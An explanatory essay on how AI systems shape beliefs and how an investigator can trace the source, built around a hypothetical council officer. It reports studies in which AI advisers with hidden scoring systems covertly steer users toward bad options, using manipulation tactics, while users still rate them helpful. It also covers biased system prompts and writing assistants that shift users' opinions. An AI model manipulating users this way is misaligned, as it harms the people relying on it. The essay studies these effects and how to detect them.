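# Identifying the source of influence on beliefs when AI systems mediate information

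## What it means for something to be the source of an influence

Identifying the source of an influence means finding out what shaped a belief or decision. Courts do this when relatives dispute a will, and election regulators do it when an anonymous leaflet circulates before a vote. The investigator starts with a message and traces it back to the people behind it. AI systems make this harder because they now write, alter, select or summarise much of what people read, see and hear. This material is called *AI-mediated content*. The person whose name is on it may not have written it, and may have nothing to gain if readers believe it.

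Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge collections of text and use them to produce new text. More than a billion people use them, most often for help with writing, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as a producer, a mediator and a receiver of information. In a public consultation, for example, AI can draft one letter, polish another and process both for the council.

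### One figure on its way to a council officer

In a hypothetical case, a city council is considering a clean-air rule that would end the sale of new gas water heaters. A council staff member has to write the advice that councillors will read before they vote. She has several thousand letters from the public, most of them against the rule, and an AI assistant that the council rents from a software company. Many of the letters give the same reason, that switching to an electric heater costs a household $8,000. She asks the assistant about costs, and its answer contains the same figure, which she puts in her advice.

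Only the details are made up. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, reported that in November 2026 Newport City Council in Wales described a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that was "only growing".

Suppose the officer's figure originated in a cost study that an association of gas-appliance makers paid an engineering firm to conduct. The firm found a range from $3,000 to $8,000, with the top of the range applying to old houses that need new wiring. Nothing in the study is false. News stories and campaign pages then quoted the $8,000 figure without mentioning the wiring.

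Those pages ended up in *training data*, the text from which a model learns. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model so that it gets better at predicting text, and a figure that many pages repeat becomes a likely way to finish a sentence about heater costs. The connection to the study is usually lost at this step. The *developer* is the company that trains the model, and its training data depends partly on what it can buy. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) gives the example of Google's $10 million bid for the internal records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including roughly 100 million emails. No one in a bankruptcy court is responsible for checking whether one failed airline is representative of how businesses work.

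Next the developer tunes the model, training it further to make some kinds of answer more likely than others. Some developers publish the documents that guide this tuning. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They write that the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but that the behaviour may not always match it. For the officer, tuning could affect whether an answer about costs gives a range or a single number, and whether it mentions who paid for a study.

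The software company that rents the assistant to the council is the *operator*, a business that deploys the developer's model with its own instructions. Those instructions go into a *system prompt*, text that the model receives before the conversation begins and the person asking usually doesn't see. One line can be enough to bias the answers. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, rebuilt a feature of the social network X in which the model Grok explains users' posts. Grok's explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts for abortion rights. The researchers removed X's instructions one by one and traced the imbalance to a single line, "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary" (quoted in Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*).

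They could do this because X had released the feature's implementation. The officer probably has no such access. Anthropic shares its system prompts, but other laboratories keep theirs private, according to the online publication Lawfare. She also cannot count on overriding a hidden instruction by asking for a balanced answer. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

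The next step is *retrieval*, in which an assistant fetches web pages or documents and bases its answer on them. These sources can be quite different from the ones the model learned from, and they can change overnight. Klonick and DiResta cite measurements by the analytics company Promptwatch of how often ChatGPT's search answers cited the discussion site Reddit. Reddit's share averaged 3.83% from mid-July to early August 2026 and 0.52% in the middle of August, and nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain why. They also describe Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that apparently stopped updating its articles in April 2026 while other AI systems went on citing it. In the officer's case, retrieval might fetch the trade association's web page and miss the council engineers' estimate, which is in a badly scanned file.

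The officer is the *user*, the person who asks the question, and her wording partly determines which pages come back. "Why is the rule so expensive?" will bring back different pages from "What would the rule cost, and who disagrees?" The assistant then condenses those pages into a paragraph, which can reduce a range to a single number. A week later she remembers $8,000 but may not remember whether it came from a letter, the assistant or a colleague. People often miss such influences even while they are happening. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment in which fewer than 30% of participants detected the bias of an AI writing assistant.

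### Three questions that sound like one

"Who influenced the officer?" can mean at least three things, because it can refer to the author of the message she read, the message's principal, or a cause of what she wrote. Here, the *author* of a message is whoever or whatever chose its words, and the *principal* is the person or organisation whose position or interest it expresses or serves. A *cause* of a belief is something without which the person would have believed or decided differently.

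In the invented case, the questions have different answers. The model generated the wording of the assistant's answer. The figure serves the appliance makers, although the developer, the operator and the officer have no stake in gas heaters. If either the assistant's answer or the letters were removed, the officer would still have the figure from the other, so by the definition above neither alone caused her to write $8,000. Without the trade association's study, though, the figure would have appeared in neither place. The agreement between the letters and the assistant reassured her, but both figures came from that study.

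A dispute in Southern California shows the same separation, though the evidence differs for each question. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against rules meant to move the market from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. More than 20,000 emails had opposed the rules, compared with the handful that an ordinary agenda item draws. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, and that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign.

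Who chose the words is in dispute. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive has denied using AI in this campaign. It is also uncertain whether the emails came from the people named on them. The agency's staff wrote to 172 of those people and got five replies. Two people confirmed their letters, and three said they knew nothing about them. Five replies are far too few to estimate what share of the 20,000 emails was genuine, and the agency drew no conclusion.

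We can only infer whose interest the emails served. Klink did not answer when reporters asked who had paid. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, which suggests a link to the emails but does not prove one.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board's vote. But the board was also under other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board to expect a legal challenge. An investigator could identify the author of every email and still not know whether the board would have voted the same way without them.

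### Animator, author and principal

The terms "author" and "principal" come from Erving Goffman, a sociologist who studied everyday encounters. In *Footing*, Goffman (1979) argued that ordinary notions of speaker and hearer were too coarse to describe talk. The essay's later version in *Forms of Talk* (1981) divides the speaker into three roles. The *animator* is the body that produces the sounds, in Goffman's phrase "the talking machine". The *author* selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The *principal* is the one "whose position is established by the words" and who is committed to what is said, often as the holder of an office or a member of a group. Goffman called the three roles together the "production format" of an utterance.

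In ordinary conversation one person fills all the roles, so the single word "speaker" works well enough. In some familiar cases, different people fill them. *Participation* (2004) describes a press secretary who reads out words that a speech writer wrote and for which the head of state is responsible. Goffman's own example is an interpreter at a speech, who says in another language what a third person wrote and a politician is committed to.

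Press conferences cause little confusion because everybody in the room knows the arrangement. The letters on the officer's desk look like ordinary speech, in which one resident fills all the roles. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) describes letters of this kind, sent to the San Francisco Bay Area's air district when it was considering a rule to phase out gas water heaters. The letters appeared to come from concerned locals, but a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of them. An advocacy group, the Bay Area Council, paid the software company. Chevron, an oil company and a member of the group, gave the group about $150,000 during the quarter of the campaign. Neither Chevron nor the group would say what the money was for, so the disclosure shows that the donation and the campaign coincided, but not whether Chevron paid for the letters.

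Cases like this stretch Goffman's idea of a principal. A resident who agrees to put her name to a letter is committed to it, which makes her the principal in his sense. The company that gains from the letter has committed itself to nothing. Anyone tracing an influence needs to find both, and for that reason the definition above covers interests as well as positions. (Anthropic uses "principals" in yet another way, for itself, the operators and the users, as the parties whose interests and instructions Claude should weigh.)

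Press secretaries and paid letter campaigns existed long before language models, but it is newer for the author's role to be split so that one party selects the sentiments and another selects the words. A resident who asks a model to tidy up her letter means to hand over the words and keep the sentiments. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether that works by giving nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including gun control, abortion and nuclear energy. They asked the models for social media posts and explicitly told them to preserve the original voice and meaning. Software classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers subtracted the original's score from the new version's.

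The models changed the meaning of the posts. The researchers' most detailed results exclude posts that switched sides altogether, because their writers would probably not have published them. Even among the remaining posts, one of Google's Gemma models shifted positions towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them towards "against". The other models behaved much the same way. The paper opens with an example of how harmless this looks to the user. A user writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education, clicks a button to improve the post, and gets back a call to embrace AI and revolutionise education for every student. The user likes the new version and publishes it.

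Nobody in this story meant to sway anyone's opinion. The models' stated views only partly explain the tilt. The correlation between the opinion a model gave when asked and the direction of its edits was moderate (0.41), and on atheism the models spoke favourably when asked but edited in the opposite direction. So a model can author an influence that no principal intended. The distortion also need not favour a side. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that heavy use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. If the residents in the officer's city polished their letters in the same way, her count of opinions for and against would be wrong, and there would be no culprit to find.

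The split can also begin before a draft exists. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who write with an AI assistant shift from drawing ideas from their own memory to judging and elaborating the ideas the assistant presents. Such a writer approves every sentence but has chosen from ideas the assistant supplied. *IdeaLens* (2026) accordingly looks for AI ideas in long pieces of writing separately from AI wording. Theories of authorship differ on whether a person who approves a text counts as its author.

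### Why the source matters when every statement is true

If the letters contain true statements, a practical officer might decide to weigh the statements and leave the question of who sent them to journalists. We can calculate what she would lose by doing that.

Suppose 70% of a good product's reviews are favourable, compared with 40% of a bad product's, and a buyer initially thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad. She reads three of its reviews, chosen at random, and all three are favourable. The probability of this is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 if the product is good and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 if it is bad. The chance that the product is good is now 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.064), or about 84%.

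Now suppose the seller picks the three reviews. If the product has hundreds of reviews, at least three will be favourable whether it is good or bad, and a seller who looks will find them. The probability of seeing three favourable reviews is then close to 1 in both cases, so the chance that the product is good is about 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, which is where the buyer began, even if she reads the same honest reviews as before.

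The display is stronger evidence when it is harder to put together. If the seller has only ten reviews to choose from, a bad product will have fewer than three favourable ones about 17% of the time, so the display raises the chance that the product is good to about 55%. Merely suspecting that the reviews were picked should also lower the buyer's estimate. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the seller picked them, whatever the quality of the product, her estimate should drop from 84% to 72%, and at an even chance it should drop to 56%.

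The Southern California emails fit this pattern closely. CiviClick's chief executive said that the company had contacted more than half a million people from its own database of advocates. It needed about one in 25 of them to send a message. Klink recalled the company telling him that "these are the results that we guarantee". If a firm can guarantee the number of objections before it asks anyone, that number is weak evidence of what the public thinks, even if every email was genuine. AI makes such guarantees cheaper to give. It also lets people set the number of objections in advance for themselves without noticing. If the officer asks her assistant for three objections to the rule, she will get three, whether the rule is good or bad.

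The objection that only the quality of the reasons should count seems right when all the evidence is on the page. A valid proof stays valid when a liar recites it, and the officer can check the addition in a letter about heating bills without knowing who wrote it. People who ask first who is speaking also often do so to avoid listening. But the buyer could not see all the reviews. The ones she saw were equally good reasons in both versions of the story, yet she should have ended up at 84% in one and 50% in the other, because she could infer more about the unseen reviews in one version than in the other. How somebody selected the evidence is itself evidence, so even a person who cares only about reasons has a reason to ask about it.

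The arithmetic also limits how much suspicion is justified. When the buyer learns that the seller chose the reviews, she goes back to 50% but no lower, because a seller of good products would have shown her the same three. Likewise, when the officer finds out that appliance makers paid for the cost study, she learns that somebody had a motive to quote the top of a range and that she should find the rest of it, but she doesn't learn that $8,000 is wrong.

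Before she can do that, she has to notice that the figure came from a particular source. She can check whether AI wrote or altered the letters and trace them to the people behind them. She has to test the assistant for a slant, a systematic tilt in its answers towards one side, and if she finds one, locate the stage at which it entered. She can then measure how far her advice moved and judge whether anyone manipulated her, which depends on who did what and how. Protecting the next consultation comes last because a safeguard at the wrong stage would leave the influence in place.

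## What people notice about the influences on them

The officer can start by trying to recall where she came across the $8,000 figure and asking herself whether it changed her advice. This takes little effort, and if it worked reliably, she could skip much of the rest of the investigation.

A person can fail to recognize an AI's influence on her beliefs in three ways. She may not know that AI had a part in what she read. She may know this but not know what result the AI's instructions or training steer it towards. Or she may know both and still not know what effect they had on her. Getting one of these right doesn't guarantee the others, so she can correctly identify a chatbot and correctly suspect it of bias, yet be wrong about whether it changed her mind.

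### How people work out where a memory came from

*Source monitoring* is the mental process of judging where a memory or idea came from. The psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues developed the leading account, in which people infer a memory's source from other things they remember, because the memory carries no label naming it.

When the figure $8,000 comes to the officer's mind, she may also remember details of how she got it, such as what the page looked like, where she was sitting, how she felt, and what mental work she was doing. She compares these details with what she would expect from each possible source. She would expect to remember a voice if a colleague told her the figure, or some arithmetic if she calculated it. If one source fits well enough, she settles on it, usually without noticing that she has made a judgement. She can also reason more slowly, for example by ruling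 out the colleague because he was on leave that week.

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AI Memory Gap* that when memory traces are faint, or similar for every source, people rely on how familiar an item feels and how easily it comes to mind. These are poor guides to the source, because a number can feel familiar to someone whether she read it in forty letters or worked it out herself.

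One possible result is *source amnesia*, in which a person remembers a fact but forgets when and where she learned it. Another is *cryptomnesia*, in which she mistakes someone else's idea for her own. Cryptomnesia is more likely when her work resembles the other person's. In an experiment by Landau and Marsh that Zindulka and colleagues cite, people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying text from an experimenter. Later, they mixed up a large share of what they had solved and what they had copied.

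An AI writing assistant produces this kind of similarity. Its text appears in the same window as the user's, often in the same font, and she can edit it immediately. If she elaborates on the assistant's ideas, as the writers in *Reactive Writers* did, she may later remember the effort and mistake the ideas for her own.

### Remembering what AI contributed

Zindulka and colleagues tested this with 184 adults in Britain and the United States. Each participant worked on eight problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans or sharing out the work on a group essay. They gave five ideas for each problem, in a few keywords, then wrote a sentence explaining each one. At both stages they worked alone half the time and with a chatbot the other half. When they used the chatbot for ideas, they had to paste its text, because the software let them delete words but not type them.

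About six days later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea had come from themselves or from AI, and then whether the wording had. When they had done everything alone, they identified the source of the idea correctly 92.4% of the time. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they were right 37.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Most of the time they claimed the chatbot's idea as their own, so they had not just forgotten where it came from.

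The pattern is easier to see if we convert the results into the share of ideas that people called their own:

| | Participant wrote the sentence | AI wrote the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Idea came from the participant | 92% | 64% |
| Idea came from AI | 62% | 21% |

Participants who had an idea alone were 28 percentage points less likely to claim it later if AI wrote the sentence. When they wrote the sentence alone, getting the idea from AI made them 30 points less likely to claim the idea. So who wrote the sentence affected their answer about as much as who had the idea. The study's design probably contributed to this, because the test showed people their sentences but not the original keywords. And 58% of participants said writing style sometimes helped them decide, though style is decent evidence of who chose the words and no evidence of where the idea came from.

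People remembered the source of the wording better than the source of the ideas, and were right about the wording at least 79% of the time in every arrangement. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had correctly remembered where an idea came from. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they rated their confidence at 80 out of 100, and were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. They rated it at 85 when they had both come up with the idea and written the sentence.

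The officer read the assistant's answer and put the figure into a sentence of her own, the condition in which the participants did worst. Rewriting a point in her own words removes the cue that would have reminded her where she got it, even though it may feel conscientious.

### Explaining one's own judgements

Even if the officer remembered every source perfectly, she would not know which of them had changed her advice. She would remember reading the letters and the assistant's answer, but she would still have to work out what difference each had made.

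The social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it directly.

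In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Learning the pair "ocean–moon", for example, made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across the word pairs, memorising roughly doubled how often students gave the linked answers. Students tended to explain their choice by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

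Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer questions about what influenced them by picking a plausible reason, much as an onlooker would. This often gives the right answer, because the real cause is often plausible. It fails when the cause is something people don't think of as a reason, like an item's place in a row or a recently memorised word.

Critics, including Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller in 1978, objected that the test was unfair to the participants. The researchers knew about the effect because they had compared many people, while each shopper had made one choice and had nothing to compare it with. She may even have been right that she would have chosen the same pair wherever it lay. This is a good objection to the claim that people are blind to their own thinking, but it doesn't help the officer, who has also made one decision and can't rerun it without the assistant.

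She can't count on her experience either. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study that gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, as heavily as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

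Requarth also points out that spotting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's view of the whole problem has shifted. The officer might reject every cost estimate the assistant offers and still write advice mostly about cost, when she had meant to write about air quality.

### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) looked for such a shift in people writing with AI. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggested continuations from the model GPT-3, which a hidden prompt steered towards one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those given favourable suggestions said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. Critical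 suggestions moved people the other way by a similar amount.

Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10% called the suggestions unbalanced when they supported the participant's own view, compared with 30% when they contradicted it. Even when the suggestions contradicted their view, more than half of participants called them balanced and reasonable. People seem to have judged bias by whether they disagreed with the suggestions. That test fails when an assistant pushes someone further in the direction she already leans. If the officer already suspects that the rule is expensive, she may have trouble noticing that an assistant is making it look expensive.

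Haste explains only part of the effect. The posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds leaned most strongly towards the model's side, but the posts of people who took four to six minutes still leaned about half as much. The researchers didn't assign people to write slowly or quickly, so something other than speed may have caused the difference.

The experiment asked people about their earlier views only at the end, when the assistant could already have changed their answers. Four of the same researchers addressed this weakness in a follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026). Dolan (2026) describes the follow-up's two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

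In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than those of people who wrote alone. Another group read GPT-3.5's arguments as a list before writing. This had a weaker effect, so new information can't fully explain the shift.

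About 30% of the people with the writing assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. Prior agreement with the assistant doesn't easily explain this shift. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer of its suggestions, so the group that accepted nothing probably had a higher share of people who disagreed.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. The researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before the writing task, which was about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side, but not in the control group. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, three-quarters of the people who received biased suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced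 them.

The researchers also warned some participants before the task that the tool was biased, and told others straight afterwards. Neither group's views shifted any less. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones have had some success against misinformation.

One possible reason is that a warning about bias doesn't tell people how far their opinions have moved. To correct for the shift, a participant would need to remember what she had thought weeks earlier. This is a guess, because the experiments did not test why opinions moved. Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on three possibilities. People may bring their opinions into line with what they have written, infer their opinions from their own words, or find that the assistant's arguments come to mind more easily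 afterwards. The last fits best with the people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions, although they may have used its ideas without its words. The experiments measured opinions only soon after writing, so they don't show how long the shift lasts.

B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass found a similar result with flattery in an older experiment. They had people play a guessing game in which a computer praised them, and repeatedly told some of them that the praise had nothing to do with how they played. Requarth recounts that these people still felt better about themselves and rated their own performance higher than people who received neutral feedback.

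### Advisers with a hidden aim

The biased writing assistants argued openly for one side, so a careful reader could have seen their aim. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advisers whose aim was harder to see. *PNAS* published the final version in September 2026.

The 233 participants considered hypothetical decisions, some financial, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others emotional, such as how to handle criticism at work. Each decision had four options, one of which was best. The bad options for purchases included a product that might not exist and a cheap one with subscription fees that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

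The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three advisers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first had instructions to help the user without bias. The second had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the user to one particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the best one. The third had the same scoring system plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychological research.

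The hidden scoring systems raised the odds that people preferred a worse option by roughly 5 to 8 times, according to the account of the published version in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). The shift was up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial cases, people switched to the best option 32% of the time with the unbiased adviser, compared with about 5% with the other two.

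Most people were still satisfied. In the financial decisions, 97.5% found the unbiased adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% for the one with only a scoring system and 78.9% for the one with added tactics. Suppose a user thinks her adviser is equally likely to be unbiased or to have a hidden scoring system without the tactics. If she finds it helpful, the chance that it has the scoring system falls from 50% to 0.868 / (0.868 + 0.975), or 47%, so she learns almost nothing from her satisfaction about which one she has.

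Suspicion was more informative. Some participants said, without being asked, that the adviser might have ulterior motives. In the financial decisions, 13.2% of those whose adviser had only the scoring system said this, as did 28.9% of those whose adviser also had the tactics and none of those with the unbiased adviser. A user who notices something odd therefore has a good reason to look further. But a user who thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is biased, and then notices nothing, should only lower that to 46%, because most people with the biased adviser noticed nothing either. In the emotional decisions, suspicion was rarer and less reliable. Between 8% and 10% of people with a biased adviser voiced it, and so did 2.5% of those with the unbiased one.

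The tactics made suspicion more common without reliably making the advice more effective. This may mean that people noticed the tactics and not the aim, but the numbers are too small to be sure. The percentages fit groups of 38 people, which would mean that five people in one group and eleven in the other voiced suspicion. A user watching for pressure would have missed most of what the adviser with tactics was doing. In the financial decisions, only 3% of its replies used urgency and 2.4% used guilt, while 30% tried to make the user feel good and 23% diverted attention.

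A user who knows her adviser's aim can correct for some of its effect on the advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical study, models an AI adviser that has an incentive to tell people what they would like to believe. In the model, people who underestimate this incentive mistake agreement for information, while those who understand it can filter out the predictable part of the bias but still learn less than they would from an honest adviser.

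Suppose an assistant always says the clean-air rule is expensive when it is. When the rule is cheap, the assistant still tells opponents it is expensive half of the time, because they like to hear it. An opponent who starts out thinking the rule is equally likely to be expensive or cheap, and who trusts the assistant, will be certain the rule is expensive once she hears that answer. If she knows about the habit, she will put the chance at 1 / (1 + 0.5), or 67%. That is the right estimate given the answer she received, but if the assistant were always honest and she knew it, she could be certain whether the rule was expensive.

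### Recognising that AI was involved

Everybody in the adviser experiment knew they were talking to an AI system. Readers of letters and articles often don't know when an AI system is involved, and it seems natural to think they would be more careful if they did.

Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, found no sign of this among 99 Polish university students. Each student read one of three AI-written conversations between a user and an AI assistant about exercise and mental health. One was accurate, one claimed, for example, that exercise "detoxifies the brain", and one included made-up claims about electromagnetic fields from muscles. The students rated the conversation's credibility from 1 to 7 and then said who they thought had created it.

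Of them, 61.6% correctly answered AI. Those who did rated the conversation's credibility at 4.11 on average, compared with 4.18 among those who thought two humans had been talking. The content made a much larger difference. The accurate conversation scored 5.30, and the other two 3.73 and 3.36. A study of this size could miss a modest effect of recognising AI, and it used only one conversation of each kind.

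A larger experiment had similar results. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 German adults a short text about nutrition that ChatGPT had written. About half of them also saw a note directly beneath the text identifying ChatGPT as the source. Only 41.5% of these readers noticed that the text had a stated source. On average, the note made no difference to how trustworthy or interesting people found the text, or to whether they intended to act on it. However, a nutritional scientist had checked that the texts were sound, so ignoring the note did not lead readers to believe anything false.

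It may even be reasonable to ignore such a note. A reader who learns that a model chose the words knows who the author is, but not who the principal is or whether the claims are true. For the officer, AI involvement matters most when she counts letters as evidence of public opinion, and much less when she is checking the price of a heater.

A reader can't safely assume that a person wrote a letter just because it sounds genuine. One experiment compared answers that people had given on the BBC's debate programme *Question Time* with AI imitations of them, and its title gives the result: *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*.

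### Signs that are worth something

Content is the most useful thing to examine, when a person can check it. The students in the health study gave the false conversations lower ratings whether or not they recognised AI, although they rated the wildest claims about as credible as the milder ones. Students who were readier to admit that their own views on health might be wrong rated the false conversations lower (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46) but rated the accurate one about the same as other students did. This may partly reflect education or knowledge of health, which Rządeczka and colleagues did not measure. Checking content would not have helped the officer, because the $8,000 figure does come from a real study and the rest of the range is missing.

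Knowing a lot about AI protects people less than one might expect. Requarth describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* found no systematic link between people's attitudes to AI and their ability to pick out AI-written texts.

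A written record avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on memory. Naaman told Science News Explores that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea started with him. The officer could likewise write one line about what she thinks the rule will cost, and how sure she is, before she opens the assistant. She could then compare that note with her finished advice, a comparison the shoppers choosing stockings could not make. Zindulka and colleagues describe a tool called HaLLMark that records a writer's prompts and what the AI contributed.

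In the invented case, she made no such note. Her chat history can still show that the assistant gave her the $8,000 figure before she wrote it down, but not what she would have written otherwise.

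## Checking whether AI wrote or altered a message

The officer can look back through her own chats with the assistant, but for the letters she has only the text that arrived, sometimes with a photo or a PDF attached. She can first look for a *provenance record*, signed data attached to a file showing which tools made and edited the file. Next she can test for a *watermark*, a hidden statistical signal in the AI output. If she finds neither, she can run a *detector*, software that estimates from the content alone whether AI produced it.

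Signatures give the strongest evidence, followed by watermarks and then detectors. A valid signature is very hard to forge, and an investigator can calculate how often a watermark test will give a false alarm. A detector's error rate depends on how closely the letters resemble the texts its makers tested it on. Unfortunately, the stronger checks suit fewer letters, while she can run a detector on nearly all of them.

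### Signed records attached to files

Suppose a resident attaches a photo of an installer's quote for $8,000. If AI generated or altered the image, the file may contain a *Content Credential*, a provenance record in the open format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Camera makers and photo-editing software also use this format, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

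To make such a record, the software calculates a *hash* of the image, a short string of characters that changes if the image does. It puts the hash in the record with other details, such as the date, and signs the record with a private key that only the signer, usually the company behind the software, should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate links that key to the company. If someone later changes the price on the quote, the image no longer matches the hash. If they also replace the hash, the record no longer matches the signature.

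An editing program that supports the format adds a new signed record that refers to the old one, so a checker can work backwards through the edits and test each signature. A program that doesn't support the format may remove the records or leave one that no longer matches the image. In the second case, the officer can tell that somebody changed the image but not how.

Even an intact record may contain very little. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary guide to complying with the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must record whether AI generated or manipulated a file, but the code only encourages them to add the name of the system and the kind of edit, such as removing an object. From a minimal record, the officer would learn that AI had processed the photo of the quote, but not whether it had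 straightened the picture or changed the price. A camera could also produce a flawless record for a photo of a fake quote, because the signature covers the file, not whether its contents are true.

Records are also easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can strip the data, and OpenAI lists uploading and sharing as further causes. If the council's web form compresses attachments, the record may be gone before the officer opens the photo. The code forbids AI companies from intentionally stripping these records when their systems process a file, but only encourages online platforms and search engines to preserve them. Because records can be lost, OpenAI also puts a watermark in its images, and has previewed a public tool that looks for both the record and the watermark.

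Most of the letters don't have a file to check. Text that someone types or pastes into an email has nowhere to store a signed record, so any mark has to be in the words.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark changes how a language model picks *tokens*, the words or pieces of words it writes in. Without a watermark, the model gives every possible next token a probability at each step and picks one at random according to those probabilities.

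*Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (Chang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with simple mathematics. The model's operator makes a secret list of a random half of all tokens. Before choosing each token, the model adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every token on the list. This multiplies the odds of a listed token against an unlisted one by e^δ, which is about 4.5 when δ is 1.5 and about 20 when δ is 3.

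Suppose the model is equally likely to write "costly" or "expensive", and only "costly" is on the list. With δ at 1.5, the odds go from 1:1 to 4.5:1, so the chance of "costly" rises from 50% to 82%. With δ at 3, it rises to 95%. The bonus matters much less when one word is nearly certain. If an unlisted word has a 99.9% probability, the same bonus of 1.5 raises the chance of a listed alternative from 0.1% to only about 0.45%.

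To test a text, the operator counts how many of its tokens are on the list. In a text without the watermark, each token has a 50% chance of being on the list, so the count should behave like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The operator then calculates the probability of getting at least that many heads by luck.

Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a paragraph that has eight places where another word would have done just as well. In the watermarked version, seven of the eight words match the secret key, compared with four in an ordinary version. Eight coin tosses give seven or more heads 9 times in 256, or 3.5% of the time. A threshold of seven matches would therefore be useless for the officer, because about 175 out of 5,000 human-written letters would reach it by luck. In a longer text, the probability of getting the same proportion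 of matches by luck, 70 out of 80, is less than two in a trillion.

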